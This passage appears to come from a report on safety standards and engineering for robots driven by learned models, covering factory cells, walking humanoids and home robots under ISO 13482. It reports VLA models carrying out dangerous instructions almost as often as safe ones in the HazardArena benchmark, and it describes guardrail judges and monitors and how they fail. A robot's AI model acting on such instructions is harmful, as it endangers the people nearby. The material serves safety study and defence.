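Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), of the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, describe a cell restricted in much this way in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*. They installed a two-armed robot on one of the company's production lines for electric motors. One arm picks up a motor and pushes three cables into holes with only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance, and the other solders them. An ordinary scheduler decides the order of the steps, and learned controllers do only the parts that vary, such as guiding a bent cable into its hole.

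The robot worked without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and finished 108 motors. Two of the 324 cables came loose. In both cases the cable sprang into the hole and vibrated, and the learned success detector wrongly classified it as fully inserted. Workers found both faults during routine checks. No limit on speed or force could have caught them, and in another product a loose cable might have reached a customer.

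Kim, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, the general-purpose VLA model from the stove experiments, on the same amount of data and gave each method 150 attempts per task. Their specialised controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time on every task. π0.5 did worse than these controllers, and on cable insertion it also did worse than conventional automation. Prompting did not redirect π0.5 to a different hole. The researchers had trained it with only one fixed instruction per task, so this failure is weak evidence about VLA models in general, but a factory short of data might train one the same way.

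The cell is less reassuring as an example of independent safety functions. A neural network is used to detect people in laser sensor measurements. If it detects something in the stop zone, which covers the active workspace, the robot halts. If it detects something only in a surrounding zone 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second crosses that outer zone in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues rely on force limits for the slowed robot, but a force limit does little to prevent a burn from a soldering iron. They call the monitor a research prototype and do not present it as a certified safety system.

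### The cost in time and space

Neuromeka's team first tried a monitor with hand-written rules, but it stopped the robot too often in the cluttered workspace, so they replaced it with the neural network. Other factories also have an incentive to reduce stops. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety stops and slowdowns as a major source of uncertainty in how long a robot takes to finish a job, which makes it hard to plan a production line around the robot.

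The distances in the table mean that the arm in the gearbox cell has to work more slowly when people are near. When a worker stands 1.53 metres away, the arm may move at only 0.5 metres per second, so a movement that takes 4 seconds at 1 metre per second takes about 8. When someone is closer than 1.11 metres, the arm has to stop. Higher speeds require more floor space. If the arm can reach 1.3 metres in every direction, the circle people must stay outside for it to keep its speed covers about 35 square metres at 1 metre per second and 69 at 2 metres per second.

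Integrators can recover some of this without trusting the model. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a camera to record where workers stand, then proposes new zones and compares their effects on cost, cycle time and space. Its robots stop at an inner boundary and run at full speed at an outer one, with speed rising linearly with distance in between. For the gearbox arm, a line from 0 at 1.11 metres to 2 metres per second at 3.39 metres would never exceed the permitted speed. At 2.05 metres, however, it would allow only 0.82 metres per second, 18% less than the 1 metre per second allowed by the full calculation.

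The way contact limits are applied could also be improved. The usual approach sets one contact threshold for the whole arm, so the robot stops even for touches within the permitted force. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, covered a UR10e arm with touch-sensitive skin and estimated the force separately for each part of the arm. This raised productivity by more than 45% in a single mock pick-and-place task, which suggests that some of the productivity lost to force limiting is due to coarse thresholds.

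The largest gains require better knowledge of where people are. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere a person and a robot could be in the next moments and let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds a similar prediction into the arm's control software, covering the robot's entire stopping movement. The methods that work at 0.2 metres need continuous measurements of the person's position, so the measuring system becomes part of the safety function. If that system is a neural network, the factory is relying on a learned model for safety.

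### Why a learned model can't easily be the safety function

The three million test hours that DeepMind's planner would need come from a short calculation. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a company needs this probability to be no more than 5%, so

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

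PL d allows a dangerous failure rate (λ) of at most one in a million per hour. Supporting that rate requires a test time (T) of about 3 million hours with no dangerous failures, or about 4.7 million hours with one. Neuromeka's monitor ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Even if it missed nobody, that run would only support a claim of fewer than 0.58 dangerous failures per hour.

The requirement is easier to meet for small robots. PL b allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a monitor for a Class I arm would need 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 arms could complete in about four months. A company could also record sensor data in many factories and replay it to a new checkpoint faster than real time. This works for a monitor that only has to detect people, because its detections don't affect what the people in the recording did. It works much less well for the model that moves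 the arm, because a different movement would have changed what happened next. With either method, the test hours have to include rare cases, such as a worker in reflective clothing crouching behind a crate. Developers who keep fixing failures on the same recordings will also gradually fit the model to those recordings.

Test hours alone would not be enough for certification either. The software rules in ISO 13849-1 work best when an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and requirements can't be traced to a network's weights in the same way.

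International guidance on this problem exists but is unfinished. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, as in Neuromeka's monitor; conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, as in the gearbox cell; and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A technical report contains no requirements, as the certification firm Nemko points out, so nobody can certify a monitor as complying with it.

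Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN, the first part will cover the same three uses, and engineers will apply it together with existing functional safety standards. The third part, which covers examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. An integrator who wants to use a neural network as a safety function today would have to develop the safety argument largely from scratch and persuade an assessor to accept it. It is much easier to use a certified scanner and leave the model outside the safety function.

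The integrator can still use a neural network without waiting for TS 22440, as long as the network can only make the cell more cautious. A camera model that recognises blades could stop the arm when it detects one, while the scanner and speed limits stay as they are. If the model misses a blade, the worker is no worse off than without it, provided nobody has relaxed another safeguard because of it. The integrator can't count the model towards PL d, and has to check that an unexpected stop is harmless. A stop may be dangerous if, for example, the arm is holding a soldering iron against something flammable.

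### How ready the models are

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed how much of this work model developers have already done. A robotic foundation model is, roughly, a pretrained model that adapts to many tasks or robots, and VLA models are the best-known kind. Kube and Hadwiger work at Siemens, which makes factory automation equipment. The survey drew 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots, covering matters such as safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. It judged 324 models that can handle objects against every criterion, a total of 48,276 decisions. A language model helped make these decisions, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of experts.

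Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. They tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest, so a model with good perception might do poorly on safety or response time. The low scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the assessment was deliberately conservative and some criteria concern the equipment and support around a model, which an integrator could supply. In the gearbox cell, the model doesn't need built-in safety features because the scanner and the arm's own functions provide the protection. Slow responses or frequently dropped parts are less acceptable, since no safety function will make such a model useful.

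In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the protection should always be separate from the model. They propose two gates. A decision gate would examine the model's plan and send it back if it was inappropriate, such as a plan to hand someone a knife blade first. An action gate would then check each movement against physical limits and block or correct any that exceeded them. They want several specialised checks because a collision filter can't recognise a dangerous handover, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

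Kim, Chen and colleagues also set out the opposing view that developers should build safety into the model through training. On this view, a trained model can recognise far more situations than anyone could write rules for, and it can choose a safe action from the start instead of having a filter interrupt it. They accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that when a trained model misjudges an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the mistake from reaching the motors. This argument is convincing for physical limits, and the gearbox arm's speed limit is in a separate controller for the same reason.

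Kim, Chen and colleagues make a weaker case for the decision gate. They acknowledge that existing checks on plans can hallucinate and can fail on adversarial inputs or in unfamiliar surroundings, mostly the same faults that made the gate necessary. A second model may catch many of the first one's mistakes, but only if the two make different ones. They also suggest aligning the internal representations of different layers to make the checks faster and less cautious. This would worry an engineer who installs duplicate channels in a light curtain, because two models that represent a scene the same way may also misread it the same way.

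Until someone can show how reliable a decision gate is, restricting the objects and instructions remains the integrator's strongest protection against semantic hazards. It also settles who is responsible for what. The arm maker is responsible for the safety functions it built in, and the integrator for the list of parts, the menu of instructions and the distance to the scanner. Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 applies to anyone who does integration work, and that many factories assemble equipment they have bought without realising this includes them. If the gearbox factory later adds "clear the scrap bin" to the menu without asking the integrator, it has done integration work and needs its own risk assessment for whatever is in the bin.

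## Walking humanoids and the unfinished standard ISO 25785-1

The gearbox factory might want a robot that can carry the scrap bin through a door and up a step to the yard. A walking humanoid could do this, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, but the factory couldn't protect people from it in the same way. When someone comes too close to the arm, the safety controller can cut the power and brakes hold the arm in place, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. The factory could tolerate an unreliable model in the arm because it could always stop the arm without relying on the model. That is much harder with a robot that has to balance.

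### Stopping without falling

Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 65 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the fall releases

E = mgh = 65 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 510 joules

By comparison, the limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person in the way, but even 1% would be about three times the limit. A falling robot can also drop its load, and Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* adds the risk of fire if the impact damages the lithium battery.

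In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced that Digit had a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power. Industrial arms use this kind of stop too. If the slowdown fails on an arm, the safety controller can still cut the power and rely on the brakes. Digit, however, has to walk to slow down. It must sense how far it is leaning, choose where to put its foot, get the foot there in time and finish in a posture it can hold without power.

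A simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a very light leg shows what this involves. To come to rest in one step, the robot must put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

d = v × √(h/g)

where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.9 metres, the distance is 30 centimetres at 1 metre per second and 61 centimetres at 2 metres per second. If the corner of a pallet is in that spot, the robot needs a different step, which may bring it closer to the person it is trying to avoid. Stopping is harder still if the robot is leaning over a conveyor with a heavy basket when the command arrives. A safety controller that only monitors speed would miss this. It also has to keep the robot out of postures from which it can't stop safely.

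Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned some of this from experience. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication failed. The next version had a safety PLC on board, a small industrial computer dedicated to safety functions, and came to a controlled stop when it lost contact.

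According to Agility Robotics, a safety PLC provides functions that meet PL d, the grade that the gearbox arm's stop needs. The PLC can override a bad command from the main software, such as one to walk towards a worker. But a performance level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the motors, and a controlled stop also needs working balance software, tilt sensors and legs. If the balance software crashes, the PLC can leave the power on with nothing controlling the legs, or cut the power and let the robot fall. A second, simpler balance controller could take over for the stop, but it would have to use the same legs. Control that copes with hardware failures and falls is still a research topic. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, identifies it as a recent trend.

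How much a general-purpose model matters here depends on what it controls. If it chooses where to go and what to pick up while conventional software keeps the robot upright, it can stay outside the safety function, as it does in the gearbox cell. If a learned network keeps the robot upright, the stop depends on that network, and someone has to show how reliable it is.

Operating hours won't soon show that these robots meet PL d. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only support a claim of less than one per 22,000 hours, which is PL a, the lowest grade. PL d would take about 46 times as many hours.

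### What the draft standard covers

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international safety standard for industrial robots that balance. ISO's definition covers robots of any shape that have "actively controlled stability" and could become unstable without power. This includes robot dogs and two-wheeled balancing robots, but not a humanoid torso on a stable four-wheeled base. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

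Some of the exclusions would suit general-purpose robots poorly. ISO excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Developers often steer humanoids remotely to record training data, so a robot could leave the standard's scope when a person takes over and re-enter it when the model resumes. A fall would be equally dangerous in both cases. ISO also excludes the hazards of handling dangerous loads, as it does for factory arms.

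In its proposal for the new standard, ISO explained why the existing ones weren't enough. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

An integrator can still assess a humanoid under ISO 12100 and would have to list falling as a hazard. But the integrator has no agreed rules for how far away people should stay, how reliable the balance must be or how to test it. ISO 25785-1 will cover only some of this, because it applies only to the robot itself. ISO plans a second part of the standard on integrating the robot into a workplace.

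The standard is still at a fairly early stage. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 ISO had sent a committee draft out for comment. The standard still needs a wider vote among ISO's members and then final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a robot component maker that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which implies publication around mid-2028. Robot Today expected publication in 2026 or 2027, but Novanta is closer to the work.

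Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN. If it keeps to the same timetable, makers of humanoids will have to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation for about a year and a half before they have a standard written for their machines.

ISO's summary of the draft doesn't mention AI or learned controllers. Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, partly to leave room for AI-driven control. This would avoid banning a learned balance controller that works better than a conventional one. But a requirement such as "the robot must stop without falling" is useful only if the standard also specifies what evidence is enough to show compliance, which is the difficult part for a neural network.

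### Barriers and site inspections

For now, factories mostly keep humanoids behind barriers. At a plant owned by the German parts maker Schaeffler, an investor in Agility, Digit carries 11 kg baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. Each trip takes about a minute. This Digit can't detect people, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier.

If the barrier is strong enough to hold a falling robot, it protects the people outside well, because their safety doesn't depend on the balance software. It also keeps the task fixed and the list of hazards short. The main danger comes when a worker goes in to lift a fallen robot that might start moving again, so the factory needs a reliable way to keep the power off while she is inside.

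American customers can also have the installation inspected. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed an evaluation at an online retailer's warehouse by a testing laboratory that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises. Inspectors in these evaluations check on site for mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers to people who interact with the machine. Agility's list of relevant standards includes ISO 12100, ISO 13849, ISO 10218 and an American standard for mobile robots, so the safety case draws on rules for other kinds of machine.

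Agility calls Digit "regulatory-approved" as a result, which is too strong. OSHA recognises the laboratory but doesn't approve the robot, and Agility itself notes that these evaluations apply only to a particular site. The employer must legally keep the workplace free of recognised hazards, so it remains responsible for a robot whose balance software it probably can't examine.

Agility wants to remove the barriers. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 (presumably feet, or about 19 square metres per robot). Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall and may be able to rest safely without power.

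A robot working without walls can need more space than one working inside them. Suppose Digit walks at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another second to stop. With the same walking speed and allowances for the person as in the gearbox cell, the required distance is 3.3 metres. Allowing for the robot toppling over at the end of the stop adds its height, 1.75 metres, and increases the circle around it from 34 to about 80 square metres. The circle moves with the robot, so people can use the floor once Digit has gone by, but in a crowded warehouse the robot would stop often. Whether integrators must allow for the fall is one of the most important questions for the new standard.

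Agility Robotics defines "cooperative safety" as robots sharing a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. The name could suggest more than the company promises, since the definition doesn't cover a robot handing someone a basket.

The safe distance also depends on the robot detecting the person. Digit 5 runs its human detection on an onboard NVIDIA computer. Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, the unfinished specification for AI in safety functions. The company wants developers to measure how often a safety model fails and why, and to keep monitoring it after the robot is deployed. Monitoring could catch a detector that becomes less accurate when the warehouse lighting changes, which a single inspection would miss, but it may find the problem only after the robot has failed to detect someone.

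Agility co-founder Shelton (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in March that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". For Digit 5, the most useful data would be how often the detector misses a person and how often the robot falls when it stops.

### China's system of standards

China is planning standards for the model inside the robot as well as for the body and the workplace. In February 2026 a committee under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework that more than 120 organisations helped develop, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The computing part includes data and the training and deployment of models, according to Huanqiu's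 *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Most of the individual standards don't exist yet. In August the ministry published a draft guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). These would include a method for grading what humanoids can do and requirements for working in "structured and semi-structured industrial environments". A workstation where a conveyor always delivers the same part is structured, while a warehouse where people leave pallets in the aisle is probably semi-structured.

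The ministry has also proposed requirements for particular workplaces, including electrical substations and appliance factories. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in substations, which is a good reason to use legs there. A standard for substations could also cover the risk of a robot falling onto live equipment, which a general standard for balancing robots might not.

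The Chinese and American approaches probably differ less than Robot Today suggests. It describes the Chinese grades as five levels of intelligence that stay with a robot wherever it works, and contrasts them with the American practice of assessing each application. But Xinhua's report on the ministry's draft mentions grading capabilities but no levels, and China plans standards for workplaces too. ISO standards also cover both the robot and its integration, although they don't grade intelligence.

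Grading could still catch misunderstood instructions, which ISO 25785-1 may miss. Suppose two humanoids have identical bodies and both stop without falling, but one misunderstands instructions whenever a worker rewords them. Both could meet a standard concerned with balance. A capability test with reworded instructions and rearranged objects could reveal the difference before a factory buys either, and a low grade could keep the worse one out of semi-structured workplaces.

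Someone still has to assess the site, because a grade doesn't show that the ramp to the gearbox factory's yard is slippery when it rains. A high grade might even make people less safe if a factory relies on it to give the robot riskier work or skip that assessment. The grade would also have to apply to a single model checkpoint.

China's plans for tracking robots could catch problems that only appear across many sites. In June 2026 the committee launched a platform that gives each humanoid a traceable identity, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the committee's secretariat, told Yang (杨, 2026) of *China Electronics News* that the committee also plans an accident database and rules for market access, and has begun researching mandatory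 safety standards. By August the platform had issued identities to more than 28,000 robots, the newspaper reported.

If a robot falls once, the factory's managers may blame the floor. If 40 factories report similar falls, investigators could find that all the robots were running the same model checkpoint, as long as the database records the checkpoint as well as the robot's identity. An American site inspection, however thorough, can't reveal this pattern.

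## A home robot that follows spoken instructions under ISO 13482

Suppose a family buys a robot with two arms on a wheeled base and a VLA model that carries out whatever anyone in the house asks for. Unlike Digit, the robot is too stable to fall over. No integrator has measured the room, listed the objects in it or written a menu of tested instructions. The standard for this kind of robot is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, makes the manufacturer and the supplier responsible for meeting its requirements. In effect, the manufacturer has to do the integrator's job for thousands of homes without seeing them.

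### What the second edition changes

The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as powered leg supports, and machines that carry people. The draft widens the scope to service robots in homes and businesses, drops the machines that carry people and gives wearable robots their own chapter. It also adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. Toys and medical devices stay outside the scope, as do cleaning robots that have their own standards. But a robot with several intended uses falls under ISO 13482 if any one of those uses does, so the standard would still cover the family's robot if it also vacuumed the floor.

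*ISO/PWI 13482*, a page on the proposed revision from the British standards body BSI, gives two reasons for the change. The 2014 edition did not sufficiently address the hazards of particular types of robot, and it did not fully reflect which parts makers could buy. The revision is supposed to set realistic, detailed requirements for each type. These should help the maker of a robot that only delivers meals more than the maker of one that serves lunch, folds laundry and fetches medicine, because the second robot belongs to several types at once.

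Most of the draft's general clauses cover one hazard each, such as extreme temperatures, unstable loads or collisions. They list remedies in the same order as ISO 12100 and usually end with verification. Another chapter covers safety functions for stopping, speed, force and detecting objects, and a mandatory annex sets how well they must perform. These safety functions would protect the family from fast or forceful movements much as they protect workers in the gearbox cell.

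Under the draft, a maker who uses ISO 13855, the factory standard that is the source of the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, must also consider whether its figures suit the robot's users, especially children and elderly people. A toddler sitting on the floor may be below the beam of a scanner that would detect any adult in the room.

The draft's clause on autonomous decisions and actions is the most relevant to a VLA model. It takes up about one of the draft's more than 120 pages, and ISO (2014) already had a clause on incorrect autonomous decisions. The 2014 edition's scope also included harm to pets and property where appropriate, while the draft's scope mentions only human safety, qualified by "primarily". The loss of a wedding ring that a robot throws in the bin may therefore fall outside the draft's main focus.

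ISO's members voted on the draft revision of ISO 13482 between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final text for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026, with the 2014 edition in force. The testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this only shows that Intertek expected a 2026 edition. The draft includes an annex that matches its clauses to the Machinery Regulation, though that law excludes some household appliances.

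### Limits, tests and enforcement

The revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects that it has no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms that could deal with the complexities of people and robots working together (IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, 2026).

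Lee's point about enforcement is the weakest, because standards are voluntary and enforcement is up to regulators and courts. The point about testing is stronger. A companion report to the 2014 edition describes tests, including some for the reliability of autonomous decisions, according to BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods*. But the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment, and ISO lets it use other tests it judges acceptable. A manufacturer that never thought of a child asking for scissors would have no reason to test for it.

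Limits are hard to set even for ordinary collisions. In 2014 ISO noted that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts. Engineers can measure the force of a collision in newtons, but they have no comparable unit for the danger of handing a particular object to a particular person. A committee that wanted to limit semantic hazards would first have to decide what to measure.

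### Why the list of hazards stays open

The draft lists significant hazards in a seven-page annex. A maker could probably complete such a list for a robot that only carries laundry baskets. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Alexander Robey says this used to be enough because engineers could anticipate most of the risks, so robots could shut down at predefined limits.

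A family can't train everyone who goes near the robot, including visitors, the way a factory can. Children may climb on the robot or put their fingers in its joints. Household objects are a bigger problem, because a collection of 2,000 gives about four million ways to put one in or on another, not counting pouring, cutting or heating. Most of these are harmless, and a maker can group the dangerous ones under rules such as "nothing flammable on the stove", which shortens the list a lot.

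Rules about objects still miss dangers that come from how objects are arranged. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. Neither the lamp nor the pitcher would appear on a list of dangerous objects, and the request is ordinary.

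### Safe and unsafe twins

Sárosi found that research on humanoids in everyday life has concentrated on physical safety. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic hazards by giving robots pairs of jobs, one harmless and one dangerous, that need almost the same movement. In one pair, the safe job is to put a power bank on a tray and the dangerous one is to put it on a stove. A robot that can do the first but doesn't attempt the second has probably responded to the danger. Without the safe job for comparison, a robot that was merely clumsy would look cautious.

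Chen and colleagues drew their hazards partly from the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and sorted them into seven categories: electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal, property and privacy. The benchmark has 51 dangerous scenarios. The main experiment tested four VLA models on ten pairs of tasks covering all seven categories. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only, then tested it in simulation about 150 times on each task in each pair.

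They recorded whether the robot finished the job and whether it reached a point where harm was imminent. A robot that brings a fork to a power socket and then drops it counts under the second measure but not the first. Averaged over the ten pairs, the results were:

| Model | Finished the safe task | Finished the dangerous task | Reached the point of imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
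| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Every model finished the dangerous tasks at least 80% as often as the safe ones. OpenVLA-OFT did the least harm because it could complete hardly any tasks, safe or dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that between each model's early and final checkpoints, dangerous completions rose along with safe ones. A maker that only improves its robot's skill should therefore expect the robot to get better at dangerous tasks too.

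The same thing happened on a real Franka arm running π0. Chen and colleagues used a soft mannequin as the baby, unplugged the power strip and gave each instruction 100 times. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. In tasks that involved handing something to the baby, it succeeded 89% of the time with the safe instructions and 82% with the dangerous one.

These rates don't predict how often a robot would hurt someone at home, because somebody has to request the dangerous action first and the models had seen no examples of refusing during this training. But the experiment shows that what a model learned from the web about knives and babies won't necessarily affect its movements. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses this knowledge, since vision-language models recognised many of the same dangers when asked directly.

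### A judge and a trained refusal

Chen and colleagues used that ability in their first remedy. A separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, checked the scene and the instruction before the robot started and again about every 20 steps. If it classified the action as dangerous, the arm held still. On average across the seven categories, the model detected 77% of the dangerous cases and wrongly blocked 10% of the safe ones. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, so the robot could still throw away valuables.

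Suppose the family gives its robot 30 instructions a day, and one in a thousand would hurt somebody if the robot carried it out. That makes about 11 dangerous instructions a year, and a judge that misses 23% would let two or three through. It would also block about three harmless requests a day. That estimate of blocked requests is probably too high, because the safe scenes in the benchmark closely resemble dangerous ones and most household requests don't. Still, a family whose robot keeps refusing harmless requests will look for a way to turn the judge off.

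The judge also took about three seconds per decision. This is tolerable before a task starts but far too slow if a child reaches for the pan while the robot is pouring.

For the second remedy, Chen and colleagues retrained the models on an equal mix of safe tasks and refusals. In each refusal, the robot approached the scene and then returned to a safe position. Dangerous completions in simulation fell from 22% to 1% for VLA-Adapter and from 33% to 4% for π0, with no loss of performance on the safe tasks. On the real arm, they fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. This is a large improvement for little human effort, since software generated the refusals.

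Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing different things to a baby. The real arm carried out none of the 100 dangerous instructions in the baby trials, but that only supports a claim that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Chen and colleagues also generated the training refusals from the same kind of twin scenes they used for testing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the robot would handle a hazard missing from the training data, which is the kind that worries a maker whose list of hazards is open-ended.

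A maker could use both remedies, since they tend to fail in different cases. It could also add a planner that refuses dangerous steps, an ability that DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests. It would then need to test all three together, because they might all miss the same hazard.

### When the robot misreads the scene or stops badly

Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, a navigation system that infers rules for its surroundings from camera images and marks areas the robot must not enter. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place. None came from the robot crossing a correctly placed boundary. This suggests that a maker should spend most of its testing on how the robot interprets a scene, since conventional control already enforces limits well.

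Stopping can also cause harm in a home. Tsai and colleagues report a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 22 centimetres in the extra 0.14 seconds. To keep a safe distance, the robot would have to take into account whether the cup is full. If the water is boiling, a sudden stop could be worse than a gentle bump.

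### Is a bad instruction misuse?

Under ISO 12100, a maker can leave a danger out of the risk assessment only if the behaviour behind it is neither intended use nor reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the gearbox arm, the user's behaviour mostly means where people stand and what they touch. For the family's robot it also includes everything they say to it. The standards don't sort instructions into these categories, but their definitions lead to a fairly clear result:

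| Instruction | Example | Category | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | A request for a "nice and toasty" bath | Intended use | Limit the temperature by design, and have the robot ask when the safe choice is unclear |
| Mistaken | A request to pour one cleaning product into a bucket that contains another | Intended use or foreseeable misuse | Prevent the action or exclude the products |
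| Conflicting | A guest asks for something from a room the owner has closed to the robot | Intended use | Decide who can set and change safety rules, and enforce that outside the model |
| Malicious | A request to put tablets in somebody else's drink | Usually neither | Secure the robot, and extend the refusals it already needs for mistaken requests |

In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids working in a care home in 2036, where a resident asks one for a "toasty" bath. A company that sells a robot for its ability to follow ordinary speech can hardly call this request misuse. Water at 60°C can burn an adult badly within seconds, and a resident with little feeling in her legs may not notice in time. The best remedy is a mixing valve that keeps the water below a safe temperature however the model interprets "toasty". Existing standards handle this kind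 of safeguard well because engineers can calculate how reliable a valve is, and safety no longer depends on how the model interprets the word.

Someone who asks the robot to combine two cleaning products probably doesn't know that they react. If the manual doesn't mention this, she is using the robot as intended. If the manual forbids it, her request is foreseeable misuse, and the maker still has to reduce the risk. Adding prohibitions to the manual therefore does little to reduce the maker's duties under the safety rules, although it may affect how a court divides the fault. In HazardArena, π0 completed the dangerous version of the cleaning-products task in 28% of attempts. Until that figure is much lower, the maker should probably prevent the robot from handling such products.

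Children's requests should be classed with mistaken ones, because a four-year-old who asks for the bread knife means no harm, and such a request is easy to foresee in a family home. The draft has a clause on protection against unauthorised use, and a maker might let only recognised adults order certain tasks. But if the robot identifies adults by voice, the voice recogniser becomes part of the protection, and the maker needs evidence of how often it mistakes a child for an adult. An adult can also ask for the knife and leave the room before the robot brings it, so the robot must check again who is there when it returns.

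ISO 12100's test of predictable behaviour fits mistakes and shortcuts better than plans to hurt somebody. Knife makers don't have to prevent stabbings, and a robot maker could argue that it doesn't have to stop a user from drugging a guest. That argument is weaker for robots because a robot, unlike a knife, can refuse an instruction. The maker already needs the robot to refuse when someone confuses two bottles of tablets, and it can use the same safeguard against deliberate drugging. Some malice is also predictable, such as a teenager sending the robot to frighten a younger brother. GRASP Lab warns that robots could inherit language models' vulnerabilities. Deliberate attacks that exploit those vulnerabilities belong mainly under the draft's cybersecurity requirements.

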